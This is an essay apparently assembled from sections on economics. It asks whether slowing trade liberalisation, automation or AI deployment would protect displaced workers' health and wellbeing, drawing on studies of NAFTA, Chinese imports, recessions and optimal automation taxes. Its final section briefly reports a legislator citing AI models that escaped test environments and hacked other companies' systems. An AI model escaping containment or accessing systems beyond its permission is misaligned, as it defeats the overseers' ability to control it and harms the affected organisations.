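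A plant closure probably does more harm when dangerous drugs are easy to get. These plants closed as opioid deaths were rising across the country, and the same closures in the 1960s might have led to fewer overdoses. Similarly, cheap vodka probably made the disruption in Russia more deadly.

### A gradual trade shock

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) brought slower change. From 1994, the United States, Mexico and Canada removed their remaining tariffs on one another's goods over 10 to 15 years. *Trading Goods for Lives* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi, 2026) compares American areas whose industries faced more or less competition from Mexico. Employment and death rates followed similar paths in these areas before 1994. Afterwards, the more exposed areas gradually lost jobs and deaths there gradually rose. An area with average exposure had a death rate 0.68 percent higher over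 the next 15 years.

For each percentage-point fall in the share of people with jobs, NAFTA raised the death rate by 1.44 percent and competition from China raised it by 1.54 percent. If suddenness made each lost job much more harmful, we would expect a larger gap, but the estimates are imprecise. Given their margins of error, competition from China could have been more than twice as deadly per lost job as NAFTA, or much less deadly than NAFTA.

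The two shocks also differ less in speed than they seem to. The estimate for China covers imports from 1990 to 2014, and the policy change of 2000 caused only part of their growth. Even a tariff that falls gradually over 15 years can close a particular factory overnight, which is as abrupt for its workers as any other closure.

Many of those who died because of NAFTA had probably not lost a job themselves. About half the extra deaths were among people aged 65 and over, and three-quarters of these older deaths were among women, mostly widows. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi suspect that some had relied on money from children or grandchildren who had lost their jobs. If so, the harm spread through families much as it may have in South Korea after 1997.

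The contrast in speed is sharper in coal mining. Britain closed most of its remaining deep mines in the ten years after the miners' strike of 1984–85, whereas Germany ran down mining in the Ruhr over about 60 years and closed its last pit there in 2018. Even if former miners fared better in the Ruhr, speed might not be the reason, because Germany also subsidised the mines and paid for early retirement.

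### Why death rates can fall in a recession

Although layoffs and factory closures raise deaths, the American death rate fell most during the Great Recession where unemployment rose most. The economist Christopher Ruhm had found a similar pattern in 2000 for earlier decades. When Finkelstein and colleagues surveyed over 300 experts about the Great Recession, half predicted that it had raised the death rate and only 27 percent that it had lowered it.

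About three-quarters of the avoided deaths were among people aged 65 and over, few of whom lost income when local jobs disappeared. Cleaner air is one likely reason, because factories and traffic pollute less in a slump. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that cleaner air accounts for at least a fifth of the fall in deaths, and possibly all of it. A recession can therefore lengthen the lives of retired people even as it shortens the lives of people in the same area who lose their jobs.

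Research covering almost three dozen countries over 200 years links small recessions with fewer deaths and large ones with more. The experience of the former Soviet Union fits this pattern. Suicide rose with unemployment in Ruhm's study but fell in the areas that the Great Recession hit hardest.

The type of job lost seems to explain why trade shocks and recessions have opposite effects. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi divided the jobs lost in the Great Recession into factory jobs and others. The local death rate rose by 1.4 percent for each percentage-point fall in the share of people with factory jobs, and dropped by 1.1 percent for each percentage-point fall in the share with other jobs. By these figures, a slump raises deaths if more than about 44 percent of the lost jobs are in factories.

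| Shock | Pace | Share of lost jobs in manufacturing | Change in death rate for each point fall in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Recession | About two years | 15% | −0.75% |
| NAFTA | Tariffs removed over 10–15 years | Over 80% | +1.44% |
| Chinese imports | Gradual in the 1990s, then a surge after 2000 | Over 90% | +1.54% |

The fastest of these shocks lowered the death rate and the slowest raised it, so speed does not determine whether deaths rise or fall. Speed might still matter when the same kind of job disappears.

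Nobody knows why factory jobs are different. Working-age men hold many of them, but losing factory jobs raised deaths whether or not the workers were working-age men. Factory workers often have better pay, stronger unions and longer careers with one employer than other workers, so their next job may be a much bigger step down. This would fit Sullivan and von Wachter's finding that deaths tended to rise most among men whose earnings fell most.

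### When jobs come and go at the same time

Job losses are only half of restructuring. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2016), in *Creative Destruction and Subjective Well-Being*, studied *creative destruction*, in which new firms with better methods replace old ones. In their model, a new firm enters each industry at a rate x. The worker at the old firm loses her job, and the new firm has to find someone to hire. In the long run:

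unemployment = x / (1 + x)

growth = ln λ × x / (1 + x)

Here λ is the factor by which each innovation raises productivity. Wellbeing depends on expected income over a lifetime:

wellbeing = Y / (r − growth) × [wage − (wage − benefit) × unemployment]

Y is total output, r is the rate at which people discount future income, and the wage and unemployment benefit are shares of output. Faster turnover puts more people out of work, which lowers the part in square brackets, but it also raises growth, which makes future income larger. If unemployment stays the same, only the benefit of growth remains.

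Which effect is larger depends partly on unemployment benefits. Suppose people discount the future by 5 percent a year. If benefits are 40 percent of the wage, faster turnover raises wellbeing only if each innovation makes an industry at least 3 percent more productive. If benefits are 80 percent of the wage, a 1 percent improvement is enough.

Aghion and colleagues then compared working-age people's ratings on the Cantril ladder across 363 American metropolitan areas between 2008 and 2011. They measured turnover as the job creation rate plus the job destruction rate. The table shows what their estimates imply for areas with the same average income.

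| Difference between two areas | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|
| Turnover 2 percentage points higher | +0.01 (could be due to chance) |
| Turnover 2 points higher, with the same unemployment | +0.03 |
| Job creation 2 points higher | +0.11 |
| Job destruction 2 points higher | −0.07 |
| Job destruction 2 points higher, in a state with more generous benefits | −0.05 |

The link between turnover and wellbeing more than doubles when unemployment is held constant, as the model predicts. This is only weak evidence that people value the growth turnover brings. Areas with more turnover also had more unemployment, and people were less satisfied where unemployment was higher. Those two facts alone would produce the increase, whatever the reason turnover and satisfaction are linked.

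The separate figures for job creation and destruction are more useful. If both rates are 2 percentage points higher in an area, jobs come and go faster but their total number grows no faster. The estimates imply that people there rate their lives about 0.04 points higher. When Aghion and colleagues adjust for individuals' age, education, income and family status, the difference falls to less than 0.01 points. So faster restructuring does not seem to make the average person less satisfied when enough new jobs replace the old ones.

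The link between job destruction and lower ratings was also about a third weaker where benefits were one standard deviation more generous than average. States with generous benefits may differ in other ways, but this result matches both the model and the contrast between Hungary and Russia in the 1990s.

People also seemed to expect the damage to pass, since job destruction had almost no link with where they thought they would be on the ladder in five years. Sullivan and von Wachter's results suggest this optimism would have been misplaced for many men with long careers at one firm.

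These comparisons have limits. Cities with many new firms may attract people who are already optimistic. When Aghion and colleagues followed each area over time, the link with turnover was much weaker, though they argue that their data cover too few years for that method. The areas also differ little in speed, with annual turnover of 23.5 percent at the 25th percentile and 28.3 percent at the 75th. And much of this turnover is many small employers hiring and firing, which is very different from the closure of a town's only large factory.

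It may also matter whether the new jobs are in the same line of work. A steelworker who becomes a cook has to learn a new trade, while a cook who moves to another restaurant keeps most of her skills. In *Disaggregating the Well-Being Effects of Creative Destruction*, Ahmadiani, Hyde and Jackson (2026) separated turnover within industries from movement between industries in 884 American areas. They found that the two had different effects on workers, and that these effects varied with education, employment status and gender.

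### Does direction matter more than speed?

For the average person, the direction of economic change seems to matter more than its speed. In the American cities, job creation and job destruction had opposite links with wellbeing, while speeding up both together made little difference. The boomtowns also support this, because their residents recovered, whereas displaced workers' death rates stayed high for decades. The comparison between boomtowns and displaced workers is rough, since the boomtown studies measured how people felt about their lives and communities and the displacement studies counted deaths.

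Speed could still matter a great deal to people whose jobs are disappearing, because it affects how many of them employers lay off. In the earlier example of an occupation that loses half its 100 jobs, employers lay off 40 people if the cut takes two years and 10 if it takes ten. If each layoff shortens a life by 1 to 1.5 years, as Sullivan and von Wachter estimate for men displaced at 40, the slower cut saves 30 to 45 years of life in total. This assumes that leaving by choice does no harm, which is a reasonable guess because earlier research on the same Pennsylvania records found that workers who left firms without mass layoffs had, on average, no lasting loss of earnings.

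## When would slowing a change down make people better off?

Slowing a change down is most likely to help when workers cannot quickly leave the jobs it threatens, cannot borrow to get through the worst years, and cannot expect the government to compensate them. The delay also makes everyone else wait longer for cheaper goods and higher output. In several economic models, the best compromise is a modest tax on the new technology or on imports, phased out over a few decades. But these models cover income and consumption, and mostly leave out health and trust.

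### Stuck in a shrinking job

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) model the economy as a set of islands, each representing one kind of work, such as data entry or sewing cheap clothes. At first, all the islands pay the same. Then machines or foreign suppliers start to do the work of some islands for less, and their cost keeps falling for years. Pay on those islands falls with it. If a machine can do a $100 job for $70, no employer will pay a worker more than $70 to do it. Real pay rises on the other islands.

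Workers on the exposed islands can move only when a chance comes up. Chances come at a constant rate, which reflects the time it takes to find a vacancy or learn a new trade. Eventually everyone has left the exposed islands and everyone is better off than before. Until then, the people still waiting to move have lower pay.

To estimate how fast people leave affected jobs, Lehr and Restrepo used research on Americans who did routine work in 1985, such as clerks and production workers. By 2007 their income had grown 16 percent less than that of similar workers in other jobs. That shortfall was about 70 percent of the fall in relative pay for routine jobs, so most of these people cannot have left in time. The model fits the data if only 2.7 percent of them moved to unexposed work each year. For workers in industries that competed with Chinese imports, the figure is 1.8 percent.

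About another 2 percent retire each year, which brings the total leaving routine jobs to 4.7 percent a year. This is close to the 5 percent assumed in the earlier example of an occupation that loses half its jobs. At that rate, only about a quarter of workers are still in the exposed job after thirty years, so a pay cut that takes that long to arrive affects far fewer of them than a sudden one.

### The best temporary tax

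A tax on the machines or imports keeps up pay in the exposed jobs for a while. Its cost is that firms turn down some machines that were worth buying. Lehr and Restrepo show that these two effects balance when:

tax rate = A × B × C

A is the total pay of workers still in the exposed jobs, divided by total spending on the new technology. It shrinks as workers leave and the technology spreads, so the tax gradually falls to zero.

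B is how much more an extra dollar is worth to those workers than to the average person. It is large when their pay has dropped a lot and they have no savings or access to credit.

C is the percentage by which their pay falls when use of the technology rises by 1 percent. If C is small, curbing the technology does little for them.

Suppose workers in an exposed trade earn $10 billion a year in total, and firms spend $10 billion a year on the machines that replace them. An extra dollar is worth 30 percent more to these workers than to the average person, and 1 percent more machines lowers their pay by 0.2 percent. The best tax is then 1 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent. (The full formula adds a similar term for everyone else, whose pay the machines raise, but that term is small when few workers are exposed.)

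Ten years later, about 62 percent of the workers are still in the trade and spending on machines has doubled. If nothing else has changed, A has fallen to 0.31 and the best tax to 1.9 percent. If 20 percent of workers had left each year instead of 4.7 percent, the best tax would be below 0.5 percent by then. The case for slowing the change therefore depends heavily on how hard it is for workers to leave the trade.

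Taxing a technology is different from inventing it more slowly. A small tax deters firms only from buying machines that were barely worth the price, and it raises money that the government can hand out. Slower invention keeps every machine more expensive for longer, including the ones firms buy anyway, and raises no money. When Lehr and Restrepo halved the speed of technological advance in their model, with no taxes, people were worse off on average. The loss was equivalent to 0.42 percent of consumption for automation and 0.05 percent for Chinese imports.

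### Automation, Chinese imports and Colombia

Lehr and Restrepo applied the formula to the automation of routine jobs in the United States from 1986, to the rise of Chinese imports there from 1991, and to Colombia's 1990 trade reform. The ranges in the table reflect different assumptions about how well workers can borrow and share risks. Gains and losses are stated as equivalent changes in consumption.

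| | Automation | Chinese imports | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers exposed | 28% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Best tax at first | 7–16% | 6–15% | 6–14% |
| Later level of the tax | 2.5% by 2010 (lowest path) | 2% by 2005 (lowest path) | 1–5% by 2020 |
| Exposed workers, without the best tax | −1 to −3% | −10 to −12% | −10 to −12% |
| Everyone else, without the best tax | +8% | +0.6% | +2.4% |
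| What the best tax adds for exposed workers | 2–4 points | 1–3 points | 1–2 points |
| What it costs everyone else | 1–2 points | 0.01–0.05 points | 0.1–0.2 points |

If workers can save, the best policy delays almost all automation or imports for the first four or five years. The delay has the same effect as announcing the change in advance, which gives people time to save and start looking for other work.

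Colombia, by contrast, cut average effective tariffs, which include surcharges and other barriers, by about 45 percentage points between 1990 and 1992. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that this was too fast. On their best path, a quarter of the extra protection would still have been in place in 2000. The actual pace would have been right only if about 20 percent of workers a year could leave the exposed industries, and Lehr and Restrepo estimate that 3 percent did. But even their best path removes well over half of the extra protection almost at once, so it is far less gradual than spreading the cuts evenly over twenty years.

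The benefits are also less clear than the verdict on Colombia suggests. Slower reform would have been worth 1 to 2 percent of consumption to 3.4 percent of workers, while the other 96.6 percent would have lost between 0.1 and 0.2 percent. Averaged over all workers, the gain is 0.03 to 0.07 percent and the loss is 0.10 to 0.19 percent. These figures are rounded, but they imply that slower reform was better only if each percentage point matters more to people who have already lost a lot. That view is reasonable, and loss aversion would strengthen it. In the two American cases, the average gains and losses are about the same size, so the result again depends on how much extra weight the losers get.

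### Debt, age and queues

A government might want to slow automation even if it put no value on equality. Suppose a displaced worker has no savings and will earn $25,000 a year for five years, then $50,000 again. She would give up more than a dollar later to have a dollar now, but no bank will lend to her. The firm that buys the machine that replaces her weighs costs and benefits at the market interest rate, so it ignores how badly timed her loss is. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) show in *Inefficient Automation* that firms automate too much under these conditions, and that slowing them down moves some income to the years when displaced workers need it most.

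In Beraja and Zorzi's model of the American economy since 1980, the best tax on automation starts at about 5 percent, rises to between 6.5 and 7 percent over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. The overall gain is 0.20 percent. Their 2022 working paper put it at 4 percent, so the size of the benefit seems to depend heavily on the details of the model.

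In *Should Robots be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) argue for a temporary robot tax to help older routine workers. In their model, people choose an occupation before they start work and can never change it. Older routine workers made their choice long ago, so helping them does not encourage anyone else to enter a declining occupation, but helping future routine workers would. The best robot tax is therefore 7 percent in the first decade, 3 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third, and it ends when the older workers have retired.

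Lehr and Restrepo mention another reason for going slowly, though they don't model it. Retraining many people at once may be harder than retraining them a few at a time. Levy Yeyati (2026) models this idea in *Too fast to adjust*, with AI as the main example. In the model, machines eventually take over 35 percent of work whatever the pace, but only a limited number of people can retrain and find new jobs each year. If more people than that lose their jobs, a queue forms and each person waits longer. Some give up and move to disability benefits or early retirement.

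Levy Yeyati compares two paths to the same final level of adoption. Going from 10 to 90 percent of that level takes 14.6 years on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one. On the slow path, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force permanently, compared with 26 percent on the fast path. About 31.5 percent of all workers are displaced either way, so the faster pace alone causes another 6 percent or so of all workers to leave permanently.

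Employers also have a reason to move too fast, because they don't pay the cost that each additional displaced worker imposes on the others in the queue. At the peak of the slow route, that cost is equivalent to 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later it is 0.46 years. The model's weakness is that nobody has measured how many people a country can retrain in a year. Levy Yeyati assumes about 2.6 percent of the workforce and tries other figures.

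*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a different reason for a tax. Laid-off workers spend less, and other firms bear most of the lost sales. If ten equal firms share a market and automating a task removes $10 of demand, the firm that automates loses only $1, so the right tax is the $9 that the other firms lose. This argument supports less automation, though, and would apply even if automation were slow.

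### Arguments for going faster

The most obvious drawback of delay is lost output. In Levy Yeyati's model, the fast route is better overall if full adoption raises productivity by more than another 7.2 percent. The paper uses two OECD estimates of this gain, about 4 and 9 percent, so the fast route is better only on the higher one. But if the country could retrain twice as many people a year, the threshold would fall to 3.4 percent, and the fast route would be better on both estimates. Expanding retraining may therefore be a good substitute for delay, if a government can do it in time.

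Adjustment costs alone do not justify slowing a change down. Mussa (1984), in *The Adjustment Process and the Timing of Trade Liberalization*, points out that workers and firms already have good reason to move at the right pace if they bear the full cost of moving and can foresee what they will earn. Delaying trade liberalization would only weaken their reason to start.

When something does distort people's choices, the best correction can be either to slow the change or to speed it up. If people wrongly assume that today's pay gaps will last, they leave the old industry too quickly, and a slower reform helps. If income taxes take part of what they would gain by moving, they leave too slowly, and the government should push them out faster, even by subsidising imports for a while. The only general argument Mussa found for gradualism was the wish to limit the losses of people in the protected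 industries. He added that when an industry can shrink only as its skilled workers retire, there may be little point in reforming faster than is needed to stop new people from training for it.

Governments may also have better ways to help those people. In *Should We Tax Trade?*, Costinot and Werning (2026) treat trade as a technology, because a country can turn its own products into cars by trading them for cars. They accept that restricting a technology can be worthwhile when its users ignore harm to others or when it moves income away from people who need it. But they consider trade policy an imprecise tool for these purposes, and argue that a government should first look for one that acts directly on the problem. If a factory closure leaves people poor, for example, the government can pay them without making cars more expensive for everyone else.

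Costinot and Werning estimate that the best tariff on Chinese goods is only 0.07 percent, while Lehr and Restrepo's tax for the same surge in imports starts at 6 to 15 percent. One reason for the gap is that Costinot and Werning also let the government redistribute through income tax. Another is that they care about how unequal incomes are, not about who is rich or poor. If one worker's pay falls from $60,000 to $40,000 while another's rises from $40,000 to $60,000, inequality has not changed, so they count no harm. Lehr and Restrepo count the first worker's bad years as a harm in themselves. Research on job loss and loss aversion suggests they are right to, at least if the aim is to protect wellbeing.

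Lehr and Restrepo agree that if governments could compensate exactly the people who lose from the technology, there would be no reason to tax it. In practice, it is hard to tell who lost a job to imports and who would have lost it anyway. The United States has a program for workers who lose jobs to imports, Trade Adjustment Assistance, but its payments rose by less than a cent for every dollar that workers lost to trade. Broader benefits reach more of the people who were hurt, but they also go to many who were not, and they may reduce how much people work.

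Generous payments would also be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the government would have to give each displaced worker about $19,000, or $1.1 trillion in total, to help them as much as the best tax does. Even if it charged other workers what slower automation would have cost them, it would still be $923 billion short.

A temporary tax might not stay temporary. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the government in their model would always gain by breaking its promise and taxing robots for another decade, because each new group of older routine workers is as stuck in its trade as the first was. If young people expect this, more of them will choose routine work.

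Colombia's government first planned to cut tariffs gradually, but it too feared that firms would not restructure and that opponents would stop the reform halfway. If a gradual reform would have stalled, the fast one may have been better, even though it was too fast in the model. Chile opened its economy gradually from 1975, but its military government had less to fear from opponents.

The best policy may be to phase protection in and then out, rather than to reduce it steadily. In Karp and Paul's *Phasing In and Phasing Out Protectionism with Costly Adjustment of Labour*, workers who leave a dying industry bear less than the full cost that their move imposes on society, so too many leave at once. Their decision depends on what they expect to earn later, so the promise of a future tariff slows them down. This works only if workers believe the promise. A government that cannot commit to that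 promise should have free trade from the start.

### Adding health and trust

None of these models includes the illness or early death that can follow a lost job. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, workers lose pay but are never out of work. Including health would strengthen the case for delay only if the pace of change affects how many people become ill or how ill they become, not just when they do.

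Levy Yeyati's model suggests one way in which the pace could matter, because more people leave work for good on the fast route. The model counts part of this as a benefit. It values a person's time outside work at 58 percent of the pay they give up, based on an experiment with unemployed people who were applying for jobs. That may be far too high for someone who is isolated and unwell. The productivity gain needed to justify the fast route, in percent, is approximately:

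8.1 × (1 − value of time outside work) + 3.8

At a value of 0.58, the required gain is 7.2 percent. If poor health cancelled out all the benefit of free time, the value would be zero and the required gain about 12 percent. If leaving work did people more harm than their free time was worth, so that the value was −0.25, the required gain would be almost 14 percent. In these last two cases, the required gain is above the higher OECD estimate, so the slow route would be better. However, many of those who leave would be close to retirement, and Sullivan and von Wachter found that losing a job at that age made little difference to how long men lived.

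Economists' practice of discounting future costs also makes health costs look smaller. Levy Yeyati uses a rate of 4 percent a year, so a year of life lost 35 years from now counts for about a quarter as much as one lost today. Someone who values a year of life equally whenever it is lost would give these deaths much more weight.

Costinot and Werning's approach can account for such harm by setting the tax equal to the damage that each extra dollar of imports does. Suppose an extra $1 billion of imports leads to five deaths that nobody took into account, and society values preventing each death at $10 million. The damage is $50 million, so the health part of the tariff is 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but even a few deaths could matter far more than the wage effects behind the 0.07 percent tariff.

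A tariff is a tax on the amount of imports. Using one to slow their growth would be justified only if faster growth made each lost job more harmful, which the comparison of NAFTA with Chinese imports did not show, or if the damage faded as exposed workers retired. If laid-off workers are dying of overdoses, a more direct remedy such as drug treatment could save more of them than a tariff, at a lower cost.

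Delaying economic change can also damage health, especially in a poor country, as the large fall in South Korean death rates during the decades of growth suggests. A rich country loses less by waiting, so the harm that fast change does to health is more likely to justify a delay there. That harm may also come from something other than pay or unemployment. In the Russian factory towns, fast privatisation may have raised men's death rate even though it did not raise unemployment, and a model based on wages and jobs would miss that harm.

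Trust is harder to include because nobody has a good estimate of how much of it rapid change destroys. If trust matters only because trusting people are more satisfied with their lives, the effect is probably small, judging by the figures for China. But a gradual reform also depends on people believing that the government will keep to its schedule. If rapid change weakens that belief, a government that starts too fast may find it harder to slow down later.

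## What does this imply for how fast AI is deployed?

Past economic changes give more reason to control how fast employers replace workers with AI than to slow AI research to protect those workers. AI models are improving much faster than employers are adopting them, and the job cuts that American employers attribute to AI are still tiny compared with the workforce. If those cuts speed up, displaced workers may have fewer jobs to move to than in the past, because AI can do many kinds of work at once. The members of Congress who want to limit the pace of AI research argue instead that very capable models could be dangerous.

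### Fast progress, slower use

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's abilities by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. At that doubling rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold during a two-year retraining course. Someone who picks a course because AI can't yet do the work might find that it can by the time they graduate.

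The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half.

These tasks also favour what AI does best, because a computer can check most of the answers, which makes it easier to train models on them. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but warned that progress in other abilities may not have. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable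 Tasks* (2026).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Five doublings make a 32-fold difference, so if real work were following the same trend, it would be only about a year and a half behind. But Naam also found that the gap is growing, so AI's ability to do real work is probably improving more slowly than METR's measure suggests.

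People also take time to start using what AI can do. More than 80 percent of 1,260 social scientists surveyed in early 2026 had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20 percent had adopted coding agents, which write and run programs on their own (PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026)). A large employer also has to change its procedures, check the AI's work for mistakes and decide who is responsible for them. This delay gives workers time, but if firms wait for years and then reorganise together, they could cut jobs very quickly because the AI they need will already exist.

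### Job cuts so far

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71 percent more than in October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They blamed AI for 20,992 of them, more than 16 times as many as they blamed on AI in October (中财网, 2026, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*). From January to November they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025.

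Over the same period, total announced job cuts fell 41 percent (Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026)). Together these figures imply that AI's share of all announced cuts rose from about 5 to 21 percent. But employers' hiring plans were up 36 percent for the year, and unemployment was only 4.1 percent in October. So far, people who lose their jobs to AI are looking for work in a fairly good job market.

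The 142,393 cuts amount to less than 0.1 percent of American workers, and AI may not have caused all of them. A company that has lost customers may prefer to tell investors that it is automating. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour-market data did not support employers' claims. But the count omits jobs that disappear when employers don't replace people who leave. 中财网 cites research that finds no mass unemployment from AI so far, but a larger effect on people early in their careers.

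Most of the companies that blamed AI in November were outside the technology industry. Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, plans to use automation to cut its supply-chain staff by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. If 5 percent of workers left by choice each year, as in the invented occupation used to explain Polanyi's argument, about 19 percent would have left after four years. A 20 percent cut over those four years would then force out one or two of every 100 workers, and a 30 percent cut would force out about 11. Making the 30 percent cut in a single year would force out 25.

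### How workers feel about AI

Too few people have lost jobs to AI to noticeably affect average wellbeing in a national survey. If all 142,393 of them became unemployed at once, and each rated their life 0.45 points lower, as unemployed people do in the Gallup data, the average among some 160 million American workers would fall by about 0.0004 points. For now, any noticeable effect would have to come from how AI changes people's work or what they expect AI to do.

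One of the few studies to follow workers exposed to AI for many years found little sign that it harmed their wellbeing. Giuntella, König and Stella (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, used a German survey that repeatedly interviewed the same people between 2000 and 2020. They compared occupations that were more and less exposed to AI, before and after firms began to adopt it. Life satisfaction and mental health did not fall significantly among the exposed workers, and their physical health may have improved a little as their work became less strenuous. When the researchers instead used workers' own reports of their exposure, more exposed workers were slightly less satisfied with their lives and jobs. But the data end before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so they cover the slow spread of much weaker AI, in a country where employers cannot easily dismiss people.

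Mathematicians have seen much faster change. In May 2026 an AI model disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős, and in September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

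*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives more of the results. Only 9 percent thought their chance of staying had risen. 77 percent said AI had made them less motivated to do research, while 10 percent said it had made them more motivated, and 76 percent expected it to make a permanent academic job harder to get.

These answers cover mathematicians' expectations and motivation, not their life satisfaction or depressive symptoms. The organisers warn that the survey was informal. They distributed it through email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to reply. The question about staying in the field did not mention AI, and some people may have had doubts for other reasons, such as a poor job market. But almost everyone replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions, so the mood may have worsened since.

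Some comments were about more than jobs. One respondent worried that AI had devalued papers that took countless hours to write, and another found it hard to go to seminars when individual work no longer seemed to matter. Few of these people can have lost income to AI yet. Their distress is closer to the loss of social place that Olson described than to the lost livelihoods that concerned Polanyi, and unemployment benefits would do little to relieve it.

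Slower progress would probably have helped people already halfway through a doctorate, because they could have finished and found a post before the field changed. But it might also have drawn more students into a career with shrinking prospects. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) argues that mathematicians would have to change how they teach, do research and communicate even if AI stopped improving today.

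### What carries over from earlier changes

Losing a job to AI will probably harm individuals as earlier job losses did. An insurance clerk who has to take a worse job could suffer from lower and less stable pay, as the displaced men in Pennsylvania did. The effects on whole areas may be different, because the job losses that raised local death rates were in factories, and the AI models of 2026 threaten office work more. Estimates based on NAFTA or Chinese imports could therefore greatly overstate how many deaths AI will cause per lost job.

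Another danger is that people who lose their jobs could also lose their health care, which many Americans, like China's state workers, get through an employer. China is a closer parallel than Russia because AI should raise output rather than cause it to collapse. Governments would then have more money to help people, though they may not spend it that way.

AI could do the most harm to people starting their careers, whereas in China and eastern Europe people in mid-career lost most. Employers who adopt AI can avoid layoffs by hiring fewer beginners, which protects older workers but makes it harder for young people to find work. Slowing AI deployment so that jobs disappear through retirement would not solve this problem, because each job that ends when someone retires is one that a young person doesn't get.

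AI may differ most from earlier economic changes in the number of occupations it affects. In earlier changes, most jobs outside the affected industries were safe. Suppose again that an occupation of 100 workers loses half its jobs over ten years. The table shows what happens if other occupations are shrinking too, so that fewer people can leave by choice.

| Workers who leave by choice each year | Workers forced out over ten years | Time needed to cut half the jobs without layoffs |
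|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 14 years |
| 3% | 24 | 23 years |
| 2% | 32 | 34 years |

If only 2 percent of workers leave on their own each year, which is roughly the share who retire, a ten-year change forces out almost as many people as a two-year change does when 5 percent leave. Spreading the change over a decade would then help much less than it used to, and waiting long enough to avoid all layoffs would mean giving up a great deal of output.

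If AI eventually does most kinds of work, deploying it more slowly would only postpone the loss of jobs, since people would have nothing to retrain for. The delay could still give time to build new ways to support people. South Korea's old people needed pensions before their families stopped supporting them. Similarly, before AI replaces them, workers might need an income and health care that do not depend on a job.

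### Who wants to slow AI down, and how

Some policies affect how fast people and firms put AI to use (*deployment*), and others affect how fast companies make AI more capable (*development*).

| Policy | Acts on | Some of its supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary tax on automation | Deployment | Lehr and Restrepo; Beraja and Zorzi; Guerreiro and colleagues |
| Limits in particular occupations | Deployment | The Teamsters union, for driverless lorries |
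| Approval before a model's release | Deployment, and indirectly development | Senator Adam Schiff |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | Development | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Full speed with stronger insurance | Neither | Costinot and Werning make a similar case about trade |

The economists who favour a temporary tax mostly had robots, older software or imports in mind. AI may get cheaper too quickly for the modest taxes in their models to delay it much. Suppose the cost of doing a task with AI halves every six months. With a 7 percent tax, AI would become cheap enough to replace a worker less than three weeks later than it would without the tax. To delay that point by two years, a government would have to make AI 16 times as expensive. The tax would work better if the main cost of adopting AI were reorganising the firm and that cost fell slowly,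 but then the government would have to tax the reorganisation as well as the AI. A small tax could still raise money for displaced workers.

Limiting AI in one occupation can delay its use there for longer without making AI more expensive elsewhere. In 2023 the California legislature passed a bill, supported by the Teamsters, to require a human safety operator in heavy driverless lorries, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Professions can also set limits themselves. One mathematician in the survey suggested that supervisors keep giving students small projects that AI could do, because students learn from them. Such rules can preserve the work people learn from early in their careers, which neither a tax nor unemployment benefits would do. But they can also protect a profession's pay at its customers' expense, and they are hard to remove once people depend on them.

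### Limits on development

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as the first bill in Congress to deal directly with the pace of AI development. The discussion draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what they put into developing the most advanced models. The center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which might allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

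The sponsors' reasons for the bill have little to do with workers' wellbeing. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs mentions models that escaped from test environments and hacked other companies' systems, and warns of threats to public safety and critical infrastructure. Someone could support the bill for those reasons and still think that slowing AI down would do little for workers.

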